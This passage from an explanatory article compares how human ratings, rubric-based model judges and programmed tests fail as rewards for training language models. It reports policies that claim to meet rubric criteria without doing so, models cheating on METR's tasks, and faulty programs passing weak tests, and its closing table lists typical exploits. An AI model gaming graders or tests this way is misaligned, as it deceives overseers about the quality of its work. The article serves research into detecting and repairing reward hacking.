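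By step 600, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of the policy's answers. One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The published excerpt of the answer contains claims that the answer includes a derivation, is at least 7,000 words long and meets the rubric. The judge gave it full marks, but gave 0.648 to another policy's answer, which contained actual formulas. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers with an instruction to ignore such claims, the first policy's average fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

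This problem was much rarer when the policy instead learned from the larger model through on-policy distillation, which trained it on its own answers. After the same reinforcement learning, the search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading barely changed its average score. The researchers suggest that imitation had taught the first policy to make these claims and that the judge's mistakes then reinforced them. But even when they removed the instruction to maximise the score, the first method still led to outlines that earned credit for content they didn't contain. For their final comparisons, they required the judge to quote the text that met each content criterion and checked that the quotation appeared in the answer.

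Apart from dropout, these repairs all need someone, or some model, to recognise a bad answer that the current rubric or judge rewards.

### Programmed tests fail too

Gunjal and colleagues point out that a programmed test is a rubric with one criterion. A program decides whether the answer meets that criterion, so an answer gets no credit for sounding confident or claiming to be correct. But the program can still check the wrong thing, and if it does, it will make the same mistake every time.

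A test can reject good work. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems graded by tests. The company examined 138 problems that its models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The audit covered only the problems most likely to be flawed, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. A developer who used such tests as a reward would train the policy away from correct programs and towards whatever the tests happen to accept.

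A test can also accept bad work. When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available, many faulty programs passed. More capable systems have more ways to pass a test with bad work. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, reported cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and said its measurements of the model were not robust. SWE-bench Verified and METR's tasks are evaluations, but training on a test with the same weakness would reinforce the cheating.

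Better results after training don't prove that the reward was sound. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites research in which models improved substantially on tasks with checkable answers even though the reward was spurious.

### Comparing the three at equal pressure

None of these experiments trains the same policy on human ratings, on a rubric and on a programmed test, and then compares the results at equal optimisation pressure. Viswanathan and colleagues claim in the title of a 2025 paper that checklists are better than reward models for aligning language models. But according to Li and colleagues, the method uses checklists to label pairs of answers and then adjusts the policy directly from those pairs, rather than using the checklist score as the reward in reinforcement learning.

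Giving each method the same penalty weight $\beta$ wouldn't make the optimization pressure equal. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$, and rubric scores lie between 0 and 1 while Bradley-Terry rewards are unbounded. A fairer experiment would compare policies equally far from the base policy, as Gao and colleagues did with reward models of different sizes. It would also need a measure of quality not used in any of the three rewards, preferably the judgement of people with enough time and knowledge to check the answers.

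Until someone runs that experiment, the evidence is enough to compare how rubrics and learned reward models fail, but not to rank them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* gives interpretability and control as the main reasons to prefer rubrics to a single learned score. The experiments with weak and strong verifiers support the claim about interpretability, because the researchers could trace false progress to particular criteria, which they could not have done with a reward model's single score for the whole response.

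An important advantage of human ratings is that raters can mark down a mistake nobody foresaw, which a verifier that applies only the listed criteria can't do. Implicit scoring offers some of the benefits of both. The judge's overall mark can reflect an unlisted fault, but it also brings back the judge's unstated preferences.

How much work revision takes depends on the scale as well as the method. Changing one criterion means editing a sentence, but the medical experiment with weak and strong verifiers used more than 12,000 training prompts, each with its own rubric. Correcting a flaw that recurs across those rubrics requires automation, which again relies on a model's judgement.

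| | Human ratings and a reward model | Written rubric and a model judge | Programmed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it leaves out | Faults that raters can't see, and qualities that didn't vary between the answers they compared | Faults and qualities that no criterion mentions | Everything the program doesn't check |
| Who fills the gap | Raters, using their own judgement, and then the reward model when it scores new answers | The model judge when a criterion is unclear, and nobody when a criterion is missing | Nobody during training |
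| Typical exploit | Agreement, length, confident tone or attractive formatting | Adding more content, meeting half of a criterion, or claiming to have met it | Passing the test without doing the task properly |
| How people find errors | Analysing many choices for unwanted patterns, or following up on outcomes | Checking each criterion with a stronger judge, and comparing answers without the rubric | Auditing rejected solutions, and running tests that the policy hasn't trained on |
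| Cost of revision | High: new ratings and a retrained reward model | Low for one criterion, higher across thousands of rubrics | Low to run again, but an expert may have to rewrite the test |
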